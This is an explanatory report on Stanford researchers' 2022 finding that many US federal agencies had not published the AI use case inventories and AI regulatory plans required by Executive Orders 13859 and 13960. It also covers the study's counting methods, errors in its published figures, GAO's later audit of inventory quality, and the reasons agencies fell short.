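# The 2022 Stanford finding that US federal agencies had not published required AI inventories

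## What the rules of 2019 and 2020 required of federal agencies

In December 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, of Stanford University's RegLab and its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), published the white paper *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. After searching public websites, they reported that roughly half or more of the US federal agencies they examined had not posted the list of their artificial intelligence uses that a 2020 presidential order required. Few had posted the AI plans that an earlier order called for.

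The "three pillars" are two executive orders and a statute. President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, in February 2019, and Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI inside the federal government, in December 2020. Congress passed the AI in Government Act later that month. The white paper calls Executive Order 13960 the "AI in Government Order", which is easy to confuse with the Act. A later version of the study, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), calls it the "Trustworthy AI Order" instead.

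### Orders, the budget office and the CIO Council

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch, based on the president's powers under the Constitution or a statute. It binds the departments and agencies it covers, but not Congress or the courts. A later president can cancel it with another order, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's main AI order of 2023. The 2019 and 2020 orders remained in effect. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed both among the sources of current AI requirements as of July 2025.

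Lawrence and colleagues describe all three pillars as carrying the force of law. This is right about agencies' obligations, but it does not mean that outsiders can enforce them. Executive Order 13960 ends with a standard clause denying that it creates any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so a newspaper or a civil rights group could not sue under the order to make an agency post its inventory. The same closing section made the work subject to available appropriations, which an executive order cannot provide.

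Pressure to comply therefore had to come mostly from inside the government, especially from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget, reviews draft regulations and issues memoranda that agencies must follow. Executive Order 13960 required OMB to write general policy on federal AI, starting with a public roadmap within 180 days. It assigned the Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), a forum of the officials who run information technology at the agencies, to tell agencies how to compile their AI inventories.

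### From nine principles to a public list

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2020), starts from nine principles for AI in government outside defense and national security. AI must be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values, including privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- purposeful and performance-driven, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks
- accurate, reliable and effective, and put to the kinds of use it was trained for
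- safe, secure and resilient, including against deliberate manipulation
- understandable to experts, users and others "as appropriate"
- responsible and traceable, with clear human roles and good records
- regularly monitored, with some means of switching off a system that misbehaves
- transparent to Congress and the public, within limits
- accountable, through safeguards, audits and staff training

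Most of these are too general for anyone to check from outside. The section on inventories is more concrete, and the Stanford researchers could test part of it. Each agency had to prepare an AI use case inventory every year, listing its current and planned uses of AI that were not classified or sensitive.

While compiling the inventory, an agency also had to review the AI it already used for anything inconsistent with the order. If an application was inconsistent, the agency had to write a plan to bring it into line or retire it, and a designated official had to approve the plan. The duty to carry out the plan was much weaker than the duty to write it, because the agency only had to "strive to" do so within 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels".

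Each agency also had to share its inventory with other agencies, so that departments working on similar problems could find one another, and later with the public. Both duties applied only "to the extent practicable" and were subject to laws protecting privacy and sensitive law enforcement or national security information. An agency could therefore lawfully complete an inventory and withhold some entries from the public version. An agency might also have finished its inventory and shared it within the government without ever posting it, in which case a search of websites would not show that the inventory existed.

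### Who was exempt, and which uses

Executive Order 13960 takes its definition of "agency" from a statute on federal paperwork and information policy. That definition covers nearly the whole executive branch, but the order excludes the Defense Department and any agency, or unit within an agency, whose functions lie "wholly within the Intelligence Community". By cross-reference to another paragraph of the same statute, it also excludes the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve Board, which Congress set up to operate with some independence from the president.

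The order applies only to agencies "that have use cases for AI" within its scope. An agency with no such uses had nothing to list, and the order's text does not tell it to post a notice saying so. A missing inventory could therefore mean either that an agency had no AI uses to report or that it had not complied. Lawrence and colleagues recommended that future mandates state how to interpret a non-response.

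As for the uses themselves, the order covers AI that an agency designs, develops, buys or uses specifically to advance its mission, improve its decisions or provide the public with a specified benefit. It makes no difference whether the system is old or new, whether it stands alone or sits inside a larger system, or whether agency staff or a contractor built it. Three kinds of use fall outside:

- AI in defense or national security systems, in whole or in part
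- AI embedded in common commercial products, with word processors and map navigation as the examples
- AI research and development

Some uses are hard to classify. Planned uses belong on the list and research does not, but a pilot project could reasonably count as either. Many purchased software products fall somewhere between a grammar checker in an office program, which is clearly exempt, and a language tool that a contractor has built into a benefits system, which is clearly covered.

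The definition of AI did not settle such cases. The order borrowed it from section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, under which artificial intelligence includes any of the following:

1. a system that can work without much human supervision when conditions change unpredictably, or one that gets better at its task by learning from data
2. software, hardware or any other system that handles tasks for which a person would have to perceive, think, plan, learn, communicate or move
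3. a system built to imitate human thought or behavior, such as a neural network or a cognitive architecture (a computer model of how the mind works)
4. machine learning and other techniques meant to approximate some kind of mental work
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting

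Read broadly, the definition covers a lot of ordinary software. Item 4 alone might include a statistical model that flags suspicious claims, which an official who thought of AI as chatbots and robots would probably never report. The order adopted the definition only "as a reference point" and left OMB to refine it later. Deciding which uses fit a definition is hard even for specialists. Before the order, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, had commissioned a survey of AI at regulatory agencies. Lawrence and colleagues recount that the survey needed a large team to decide, among other things, whether each use counted as machine learning.

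### The timetable

Each deadline in the order's inventory section depended on the one before it, so a delay in the first pushed back the rest. Trump signed the order on December 3, 2020, giving the CIO Council until February 1, 2021 to publish its instructions. The council released them in October 2021, about eight months late, and set March 22, 2022 as the due date for the first inventories. That date is 180 days after September 23, 2021, so the council presumably considered its work complete shortly before the October release. The instructions included a template with only five required fields for each use.

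The table compares the dates that would have applied after an on-time start with the dates that did apply. The last three rows show the latest possible dates for an agency that finished its inventory on the due date.

| Step | Time allowed in the order | If the instructions had been on time | As it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO Council publishes instructions | 60 days after the order | February 1, 2021 | October 2021 |
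| Agencies complete inventories | 180 days after the instructions | July 31, 2021 | March 22, 2022 |
| Agencies share inventories with one another | 60 days after completion | September 29, 2021 | May 21, 2022 |
| Agencies write plans to fix or retire non-compliant uses | 120 days after completion | November 28, 2021 | July 20, 2022 |
| Agencies publish inventories | 120 days after completion | November 28, 2021 | July 20, 2022 |

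The Stanford team searched between late October and mid-November 2022. By then, an agency that had completed its inventory on time was at least three months past its deadline to publish it. The 120 days for publication run from the day an agency completes its inventory, so for an agency that missed the March deadline and never completed one, the publication period had, strictly speaking, never begun.

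### Three different plans

Each of the three pillars also called for agencies to write plans, all described with the same phrase, to "achieve consistency" with something, so readers understandably mix them up. The plans differ in subject, in who had to write them, and in whether anyone outside government could expect to see them.

Agency AI Plans come from Executive Order 13859, which was mainly about national competitiveness. Its six objectives included investment in research, access to government data and computing, technical standards and the AI workforce. Section 6, on regulation, directed OMB to issue a memorandum on how agencies should approach the regulation of AI, and then gave agencies with regulatory powers 180 days to review those powers and submit plans. An Agency AI Plan therefore covers AI made or used by others, such as companies making medical devices or driverless cars, rather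 than the agency's own software. OMB issued the memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, in November 2020, more than a year behind schedule. It included a template for each agency to set out its legal authority over AI, the information it collected about AI from the firms it regulates, and any rules it was considering. Agencies were to submit the plans by May 2021 and post them online. The Stanford researchers could not find most of these plans.

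Section 104 of the AI in Government Act gave OMB 270 days, until September 2021, to issue a memorandum on how agencies should acquire and use AI, including how to find and reduce discriminatory effects. Within 180 days of that memorandum, each agency was to post either a plan to follow it or a written statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. GAO reported in December 2023 that agencies could not write their plans because OMB had not issued the memorandum. OMB issued it in March 2024, well after the Stanford search. It would therefore be a mistake to fault any agency for lacking a section 104 plan in 2022, because the 180 days had not begun.

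The plans under Executive Order 13960 are for fixing or retiring AI applications that break the nine principles. They needed approval inside the agency, but the order does not require agencies to publish them, so a plan's absence from an agency's website is not evidence that the agency failed to write one.

The AI in Government Act also gave duties to two particular agencies. It created an AI Center of Excellence in the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help other agencies adopt AI. It required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to define AI jobs as an occupational category.

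### The inventory becomes a statute

Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law through the Advancing American AI Act, part of the *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023*. The Senate passed the defense bill on December 15, 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*. The white paper appeared on December 20, and President Biden signed the bill on December 23.

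The Act's inventory provision, now a note in Title 40 of the U.S. Code, follows the order closely. Within 60 days, OMB had to require the head of each agency to prepare and maintain an inventory of current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies and make it public, again "to the extent practicable". The Act lets OMB decide how agencies publish the inventories. Congress also encouraged OMB, but did not require it, to have an agency host a single online directory.

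The Act uses the same base definition of "agency" as the executive order but does not exclude independent regulators, so on its face it covers bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It exempts the Defense Department from the inventory requirement and every element of the intelligence community from the whole Act. Congress did not include the order's duty to review existing systems and fix or retire the bad ones, so that duty still rests on the order alone.

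Under the Act, OMB must keep the inventory requirement in force only "for a period of 5 years". Those five years seem to run from the 60-day deadline for OMB to act, which would carry the duty into February 2028. Two other provisions of the Act lapse exactly five years after enactment, on December 23, 2027, but the inventory provision has no such clause. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites both the Act and Executive Order 13960 as grounds for the annual inventory. The order has no end date, so if Congress lets the statutory duty expire, the order would still require an inventory until a president revokes it.

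## The Stanford count of missing inventories and plans

Lawrence and colleagues checked whether agencies had posted the documents that the two executive orders required. They searched much as a member of the public would, starting in late October 2022. Their findings on inventories are current to at least November 11, with some spot checks in early December, and their findings on Agency AI Plans to November 23.

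They tried four routes to each agency's AI use case inventory:

- the page on the agency's own website where the CIO Council had encouraged agencies to post it
- a Google search for the agency's name and the words "artificial intelligence use case inventory", tried again with the acronym if the full name turned up nothing
- the same words in the agency's own search box
- the list of agency inventories on the website of the National AI Initiative, a federal program with an office in the White House

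They searched for Agency AI Plans the same way, but checked a different page on the agency's website and included the number of OMB's memorandum in the search terms. A document counted if they found it by any one of these routes.

The researchers deliberately kept their search methods simple. They accept that they may have missed some inventories, but argue that disclosure has to be accessible to be effective. That is a fair standard for public disclosure, but a weaker test of whether agencies had done the work, because the CIO Council had told them to upload their finished inventories to MAX, a site for federal staff. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary of the white paper that agencies "have failed to file an inventory", which a search of public websites cannot establish.

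### Which agencies counted

The government had not published a list of the agencies that Executive Order 13960 covered, so Lawrence and colleagues built their own list of 220. They started with the 278 agencies and sub-agencies in a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States and removed those the order exempts, including 19 independent regulatory agencies. They also removed a few bodies that had closed, changed names or never opened, such as a national association of insurance agents and brokers that Congress created in 2015 but nobody set up. They added the Executive Office of the President, though they conceded that it is probably not an "agency".

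The list of 220 entries includes Cabinet departments alongside their own bureaus, and three rural services within one branch of the Agriculture Department have separate entries. A single percentage for the whole list would have given all of these equal weight, but the order gave the researchers no good way to choose a narrower list. It did not specify whether a sub-agency should publish its own inventory or leave that to its parent agency, and it did not require agencies without AI to report that they had none.

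The researchers calculated the result six ways, using three groups of agencies and two methods of counting. The first group was the full list. The second included only agencies with more than 400 employees, because the researchers reasoned that small agencies have fewer resources for this kind of work. The third and narrowest included only agencies that already had a known use of AI.

Both of the narrower groups come from an earlier Stanford project. The Administrative Conference commissioned the project's report, *Government by Algorithm*, which Stanford HAI's *AI’s Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (2020) summarizes. The project's team searched for AI at 142 large agencies between January and August 2019 and found 157 uses at 64 of them. Lawrence and colleagues removed agencies that were exempt from the order or no longer existed, which left 125 large agencies, 49 of them with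 known AI uses.

The table gives the number of agencies in each group without a published inventory.

| Group | Sub-agencies counted separately | Parent agencies only |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies in scope | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Known AI uses in 2019 | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The bottom row is the best evidence of non-compliance, since these agencies probably had something to report. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, later reported, citing Lawrence, that more of the parent agencies in this row had since published.

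### How the Justice Department was both present and missing

The two columns treat a department's inventory very differently, as Lawrence and colleagues show with the Justice Department. Justice had published an inventory, so it counts once in the right-hand column, as a success.

The left-hand column lists Justice as 15 entries, one for the department and 14 for its sub-agencies. The researchers credited a sub-agency only if the parent's inventory listed at least one use under that sub-agency's name. Justice's inventory listed uses by the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, as well as two uses by offices that were not among the 14. The department, the DEA and the FBI therefore count as having an inventory. The other 12 entries count as missing, which gives Justice a failure rate of 80 percent even though the department had posted its inventory.

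Some of those 12 may have ignored a request from headquarters for information, while others may have had no AI, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers also marked agencies as missing if they had reported no use of their own, even where there were signs of AI use. For example, the Interior Department's inventory described projects that the U.S. Geological Survey ran with the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, but the researchers marked both partners as missing.

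This matters for the study's largest figure. If the study counts each parent agency that posted an inventory as one entry, as it does Justice, then 61 of the 168 missing entries are parent agencies and the other 107 are sub-agencies, an unknown number of them inside departments that had published. "168 of 220 agencies and sub-agencies had no inventory or entries of their own" is therefore a more accurate summary than "168 agencies had no inventory."

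### What "most agencies" means

In an appendix to the 2023 conference paper, Lawrence and colleagues report figures that seem to contradict the headline finding. The Chief Financial Officers (CFO) Act of 1990 covers 24 large departments and agencies, of which 22 were subject to the order. Of those 22, 17 (77 percent) had published an inventory or declared that they had no relevant uses. The rate was 71 percent for members of the CIO Council.

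Of the 78 parent agencies, 17 had posted inventories, the same number as among the 22 CFO Act agencies. Because every CFO Act agency is a parent agency, these must be the same 17. The other 5 CFO Act agencies and all 56 remaining parent agencies had therefore posted no inventory.

Whether "most agencies" had failed to publish therefore depends on which agencies are included. The statement is true of all 220 entries, all 78 parent agencies and, by either count, the large agencies. It is not quite true of agencies with known AI uses, and it is false of the CFO Act agencies, more than three quarters of which had posted something. The white paper's phrase "roughly half or more" fits the six main results but not the appendix figure.

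The other 56 include the Postal Service, the National Archives and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which the researchers classed as large agencies with known uses of AI. Neither the order nor the CIO Council's instructions limited the duty to CFO Act agencies.

The researchers did not count the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) the same way in every group. HUD had posted a notice that it had no relevant AI uses, and they accepted this as an inventory for the full list, the large agencies and the CFO Act figure. For the group with known uses, they counted HUD as missing because the 2019 search had found AI there and they had found more recent evidence too. This is defensible, since that group exists to test such claims, but one of the 11 parent agencies counted as missing had posted a notice.

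The 2019 search is also an imperfect guide to 2022. It included tools that agencies had only considered using, some of which may never have gone into service. But it covered only machine learning, a narrower field than the order's definition of AI, and it probably missed agencies that had started using AI in the three years since. When the researchers rechecked the 23 parent agencies, they remained unsure about the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission. The count most favorable to the agencies leaves out these two and gives HUD credit for its notice. In that count, 8 of 21 inventories were missing, or 38 percent, compared with the published 48 percent.

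### Five AI plans out of 41

Agency AI Plans were rarer than inventories. Lawrence and colleagues found plans from 5 of the 41 agencies they examined, or 12 percent, a year and a half after the plans were due.

The number of agencies required to publish plans is also an estimate. Executive Order 13859 required plans from "implementing agencies" with regulatory authority and let the heads of a White House committee on AI decide which agencies were implementing agencies. The researchers found no public list, and they got no answer when they asked a member of the committee. They counted the cabinet-level departments and agencies, the 19 independent regulatory agencies (which the inventory order exempts but OMB's memorandum on AI regulation addressed) and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID).

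Some of the 41 agencies may not have been required to publish a plan, but leaving out the doubtful cases does not change the result much. None of the 19 independent regulators had published one, and without them, 17 of the remaining 22 agencies, or 77 percent, still had no published plan. The 17 included the Transportation Department, which oversees aviation and vehicle safety, and OMB itself, which had written the instructions. The Homeland Security and State Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had each published a strategy that touched on AI, but the researchers judged that none of these gave the detail on regulation that OMB had asked for.

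The five published plans differed enormously. OMB's template had five fields to fill in, and the table summarizes the answers.

| Agency | Laws giving authority over AI | Information collected about AI | Priority AI uses | Barriers in regulation | Planned regulatory actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 11 | 32 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Veterans Affairs | None | None | 14 | 3 | None |
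| Environmental Protection Agency | None | None | None in the private sector; a few of interest to the agency itself | None | None |
| USAID | None | None | None | None | None |
| Energy | None | None | None | None | None |

Health and Human Services wrote a detailed plan. It listed two statutes that do not mention AI but might give the department indirect authority over health data or technology. Its priority uses included an algorithm for wrist fractures, and the barriers it described included data silos and worries about privacy law. Lawrence and colleagues link this detail to the department's broader AI effort, which included an AI strategy, a handbook on trustworthy AI, and an action plan for AI in medical devices at the Food and Drug Administration, one of its sub-agencies.

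The Energy Department wrote "None" in every field of its plan. It still counts among the 5 agencies out of 41 with a plan, as Health and Human Services does, because the researchers were counting whether a plan existed. They doubt that all five agencies made a serious attempt to identify their powers, although they credit USAID, whose answers had no more substance than the Energy Department's, with a commitment to transparency. A blank plan at least shows that the agency claims no authority over AI, which the public can't learn from a missing one. But only one of the 41 agencies published a plan naming a law it could use to regulate AI.

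### The check of 45 legal requirements

Lawrence and colleagues checked for the inventories and plans as part of a larger review. They went through both executive orders and the AI in Government Act line by line, listed each instruction that a federal body "shall" do something, and looked for public evidence that the body had done it. They found 46 instructions and set one aside because its deadline had not passed.

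They sorted the instructions by type. Some had a date, some asked for a result without a date, and some were continuing duties, such as taking AI into account in research budgets. Then they gave each a status:

- *Implemented* if the required result existed, even if it was late, or if public information strongly supported the view that agencies were carrying out a duty with no set product.
- *Not implemented* if a deadline had passed and no public information confirmed the result, or if public information strongly suggested that nothing had happened.
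- *Unknown* if public reporting was absent or unclear, often because nobody had required any.

Where the evidence was ambiguous they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt, assuming at least a good-faith effort. The results, as of November 23, 2022, were:

| Source of the requirements | Number | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 23 | 9 (39%) | 13 (57%) | 1 (4%) |
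| Executive Order 13960 | 16 | 2 (13%) | 12 (75%) | 2 (13%) |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

Stanford HAI and the researchers summarize this as fewer than 40 percent verified, which is correct but imprecise, since the total is 27 percent. The summary is also easy to misread as a finding that agencies had neglected the rest, but for most of the 45, the researchers could not tell whether they had.

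The tracker has separate lines for preparing an inventory and for publishing it. The researchers marked the duty to publish as not implemented and the duty to prepare as unknown, because they had evidence about publication but not about preparation. They also gave one mark for the government as a whole, with no partial credit for the 17 parent agencies that had posted inventories.

The seven failures were the Agency AI Plans, the publication of inventories, OMB's roadmap for its AI policy and four duties under the AI in Government Act. Two of those four belonged to the Office of Personnel Management, which had to plan and then create an AI job category. The other two were OMB's memorandum on how agencies should use AI and the plans that agencies were to write in response. The researchers treated the response plans as due in April 2022, which is harsh because the 180 days for writing them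 had not begun. Without that item, the total would be 6 failures out of 44.

### Errors in the published figures

Several numbers in the 2023 conference paper are inconsistent. The discrepancies do not change the main findings, but a writer who copies the wrong line could get a result backwards.

- **Reversed headings.** In the summary table of the 45 requirements, Lawrence and colleagues have the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings the wrong way round. Read literally, the table makes the AI in Government Act the best implemented of the three, at 67 percent, when it was the one with the most failures. The detailed tables in the appendix have the right order.
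- **Eleven or twelve requirements.** The text gives 11 of 45 as implemented, "or roughly 27 percent". The detailed tables add up to 12, and 12 is the number that makes 27 percent. Eleven would be 24 percent.
- **Eleven or twelve inventories.** The text has only 11 of the 23 large parent agencies with known AI uses publishing an inventory. The appendix names 12 that had published and 11 that had not, and the table of six results also has 11 missing. The text seems to have swapped the two.
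- **The unknown share for Executive Order 13960.** One passage in the appendix puts it at 54 percent. The tables give 12 of 16, or 75 percent.
- **The deadline.** The text treats March 2022 as the date for posting inventories, when it was the date for completing them and uploading them to MAX.
- **Interior and Transportation.** A note lists both departments among those that posted an inventory or explanation after the white paper came out, yet the appendix already credits both with inventories in November 2022. They may have posted new versions.

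### Limits the researchers concede

Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information and that agencies may have done more than was visible. They respond that agencies had missed many deadlines in a very fast-moving field, and that the difficulty of checking was itself revealing. This is a good argument about inventories and AI plans, which agencies were supposed to make public. It is weaker for the 26 requirements with unknown status, since many of them didn't require agencies to publish anything, and the lack of a public record is therefore only weak evidence of neglect.

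A second objection is that federal agencies miss deadlines in every field, and AI may be no worse. The researchers concede that this may be true and say there are few comparable studies outside AI. They cite one exception, a GAO review of how agencies carried out a 2018 law on open government data. They argue that weak capacity matters in a field as consequential as AI, whether or not it is unusual. That is reasonable, but the study cannot show that agencies handled the AI orders worse than other mandates.

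They also concede that the 45-requirement check weights every provision equally, so setting up a new office counts the same as sending a single report. They published the full tracker so that readers can apply their own weights, and they argue that a weighted score would still show a poor government record, because several of the most important requirements had not been met. The list of failures mostly supports this argument. It includes OMB's memorandum on agency use of AI, which agencies needed before they could write their own plans.

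## What published inventories left out, and why agencies fell short

In the Stanford count, Lawrence and colleagues included any inventory an agency had posted, however little it contained. They also compared several inventories with other public records, such as privacy assessments and performance reports, and found AI systems that agencies had described in those records but had not listed.

### Systems missing from the lists

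The clearest omission is the Traveler Verification Service, a facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses to check people entering and leaving the country. The Homeland Security Department, which includes CBP, listed other CBP uses of AI in its inventory but not this one. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, since CBP was already publicizing the system. It had aimed to be "aggressively transparent" about its biometric checks, had published six privacy impact assessments and 13 preliminary privacy analyses, and ran a public website on the subject. Confusion over what counts as AI is also an unlikely reason, since facial recognition fits almost any definition.

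The Social Security Administration's omission is less clear-cut. Its inventory listed five uses, but not the Anti-Fraud Enterprise System, predictive software that picks out high-risk transactions for further review. The agency had published a privacy assessment of the system and described it in performance reports. The system did not seem to be fully in service, but the order also covers planned uses. The agency might have considered fraud detection too sensitive to list, although it had already disclosed the system publicly.

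The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used machine learning to detect refund fraud in its Return Review Program, which several oversight bodies had criticized. The system was not listed in a public inventory because neither the IRS nor its parent, the Treasury Department, had posted one.

The Energy Department listed 45 uses, from only three of its offices: 34 from Idaho National Laboratory, 10 from the Office of Electricity and 1 from Brookhaven National Laboratory. In 2020, its Office of Fossil Energy alone had reported "over 60 AI-enabled projects underway". The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the order exempts research and development, and many of the 60 projects may have been research. The pattern of reporting is better evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Each of the three offices named a single contact for all its uses, so Lawrence and colleagues think it plausible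 that these offices had put someone in charge of reporting and the others had not.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather and ocean agency within the Commerce Department, listed 36 scientific uses of AI, nearly three quarters of the department's 49. The U.S. Geological Survey supplied 55 of the Interior Department's 65. In 2022, these inventories covered a lot of environmental science but did not mention face matching at the border, which affects individual travelers much more directly. The length of an inventory is therefore a poor guide to how much AI an agency used, or how much its AI mattered.

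Agencies also gave very different amounts of detail about the systems they did list. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services estimated that a fingerprint model could catch 98 percent of rejected submissions and might have saved 42,763 extra appointments in 2020, but would have required retaking prints in 11 percent of encounters. In its entry for software that ranks incoming tips, the FBI said it could test and audit the software but gave no measure of performance. The order did not appear to require one.

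### GAO's audit of 23 agencies

GAO published a broader check of the inventories' quality in December 2023, after 20 months of work covering the 23 civilian CFO Act agencies. Its auditors could read the inventories agencies had submitted to OMB as well as the public versions, and could question the officials involved.

Twenty agencies reported 1,241 AI uses, of which 888 were public. NASA reported the most, with 390, followed by Commerce with 285. The other three agencies, HUD, the Small Business Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said they had no AI uses, though the commission was exempt from the order. Almost half of the 1,241 uses were only planned. Agencies reported about 200 as in operation and gave no status for 346.

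Five agencies gave complete information for every use they reported: the Education and Justice Departments, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration. GAO found gaps or errors in the other 15 agencies' inventories, and some inventories had several kinds of problems.

| Problem | Agencies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | Included contacts, responsible offices and life cycle stages |
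| Life cycle stage not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 uses |
| Research and development included by mistake | 9 | 277 uses |
| Entries the agency later decided were not AI | 2 | 15 at the State Department; Homeland Security also had some |
| Duplicate entries | 4 | Included eight with matching names and summaries |

Some of these faults are minor. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) entered "FDA approved" as a life cycle stage, which was not a permitted answer but was still informative. The 277 research entries matter more, because they make up 22 percent of the total, which falls to 964 without them. Agencies therefore mistakenly omitted some systems that seemed to belong in an inventory and included others that did not.

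GAO's audit also used "complete" in a narrow sense. GAO checked whether agencies had filled in the required fields for each use they reported, and looked for duplicates and entries that did not belong, but it did not search for systems that agencies had failed to report. The Social Security Administration could therefore count as complete even though Lawrence and colleagues had found its anti-fraud system missing from the public list.

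### What outsiders and auditors could each find

The Stanford researchers could cover far more agencies than GAO, with 220 entries against GAO's 23, and could test agencies' claims against outside evidence. GAO recorded HUD and the Small Business Administration as having no AI uses because the agencies reported none. The Stanford researchers were more skeptical, citing a 2021 news report about HUD's use of AI to fight grant fraud and a 2020 article about AI in the processing of the Small Business Administration's pandemic payroll loans.

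GAO later became more critical of the Small Business Administration, finding in 2026 that the agency had failed to publish required inventories from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven AI uses, all in early development. This shows the risk of accepting an agency's word that it has no AI to report, though it does not prove that the agency had any in 2023.

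GAO could find information that agencies had not published. The National Science Foundation had posted a statement that it had no AI uses meeting the order's requirements, but it told GAO that it did have AI uses, all of them internal. An outsider reading only the posted statement would reasonably have concluded that the foundation did not use AI.

At the Commerce Department, for example, Lawrence and colleagues counted 49 uses in the public inventory, while GAO counted 285 in the department's reporting for fiscal year 2022. Part of the difference may come from later revisions, and GAO found duplicates and research projects among Commerce's entries. But a researcher with only the public list could not have known that the longer one existed.

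GAO could also check duties that the order did not require agencies to perform in public, such as planning how to fix or retire AI that violated the order's principles. Lawrence and colleagues had to mark this duty as unknown, but GAO found that ten agencies had a plan, two had part of one and eight had none. Commerce and Interior explained that they had already judged all their uses to be consistent with the order.

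Neither study could count the AI systems missing from the inventories, because that would take a search inside each agency. GAO later examined the IRS more closely and reported in March 2026 that the agency's inventory had 126 active uses as of June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could learn of at most 61. GAO also recommended that the IRS clarify its internal communications so that all AI uses reach the inventory, which suggests that even the internal list might have been incomplete.

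### What became of GAO's recommendations

In its 2023 audit, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen of the recommendations were each for one agency to complete its inventory and bring it into line with the instructions. Ten agencies agreed with all of their recommendations, three agreed in part and four took no position. OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy each rejected one recommendation.

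On its web page for the audit, GAO lists four recommendations as implemented and 31 as open, including all 15 on inventories. The newest dated entries are from August 2024, so some agencies may have acted since then. Homeland Security and VA had sent GAO their 2023 inventories, but GAO found required information missing from both. The Transportation Department had sent one that followed an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy.

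Two of the four implemented recommendations concerned temporary job rotations that could spread AI expertise around the government. The third asked the Transportation Department for a plan on AI regulation, which the department submitted to OMB in April 2024. The fourth asked OMB for a public roadmap of its AI policy. GAO accepted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as that roadmap because it listed actions and deadlines for OMB. President Trump has since rescinded the order, but the recommendation remains closed. GAO noted in September 2025 that OMB had issued two new memoranda after the rescission.

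### Too little staff and expertise

Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor record mainly to a lack of "bureaucratic capacity", meaning too few staff, too little technical expertise and a lack of committed leadership. They infer this from public documents and earlier research on government agencies, and say they do not rule out other explanations.

"Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy" cites an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60 percent into industry. The paper's own results also fit the theory that staffing shortages held agencies back, since the large CFO Act agencies published inventories at a much higher rate than the rest. But these agencies also have closer ties to OMB and probably more AI to report, so the pattern doesn't show how much staffing mattered.

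GAO's interviews provide some direct support. Interior blamed limited resources for its failure to write a plan on AI regulation. The Office of Personnel Management said competing legislative priorities had delayed its work on an AI job category. More recently, GAO warned that skills gaps could substantially affect the IRS's ability to keep expanding its use of AI.

However, a shortage of AI experts is a less convincing explanation for a missing inventory entry. Someone with a list of an agency's systems could have filled in the CIO Council's five required fields without a PhD. CBP had enough staff to write six privacy assessments of its biometric program. Its problem looks more like poor coordination between the people who knew about the system and the people who compiled the inventory, though no account from CBP confirms this. The researchers define capacity broadly enough to include coordination,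 but more hiring would not necessarily improve coordination.

### Unclear rules

The evidence for confusion about the rules is stronger, because several agencies told GAO about it themselves.

The scope of the inventories was unclear from the start. The State Department reported 15 uses that it later decided were not AI. It also listed research projects because it expected to use them eventually. VA argued that its research entries were legitimate, and GAO changed its draft report to agree. The executive order excluded research, but the CIO Council's instructions allowed research projects that had produced something for the agency, such as a paper, so an agency that followed the instructions could appear to violate the order.

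The word "agency" was also unclear. The rules did not specify how sub-agencies should report their AI uses, and they left some agencies unsure whether they had to produce an Agency AI Plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 civilian agencies as "implementing agencies", but it had no record of notifying them. One agency told GAO that it was "likely" on the list, and two did not know. The office replied that the order did not require it to notify anyone. GAO accepted this but said that agencies could hardly be expected to know their status without being told.

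Agencies without AI did not have to report that they had none. This mainly causes problems for anyone trying to measure compliance, but it also made non-compliance easy to miss.

Unclear rules do not explain all of the omissions and errors. Facial recognition is plainly AI, and CBP's parent department had already accepted that its inventory should include CBP's uses. A vague definition also does not explain why 13 agencies left out information that the template required. GAO heard other reasons for some of the errors, including staff mistakes.

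### An outgoing president's order

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 a month after losing the 2020 election. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that agencies may put less effort into an order they expect the next president to drop, or may even see it as less legitimate.

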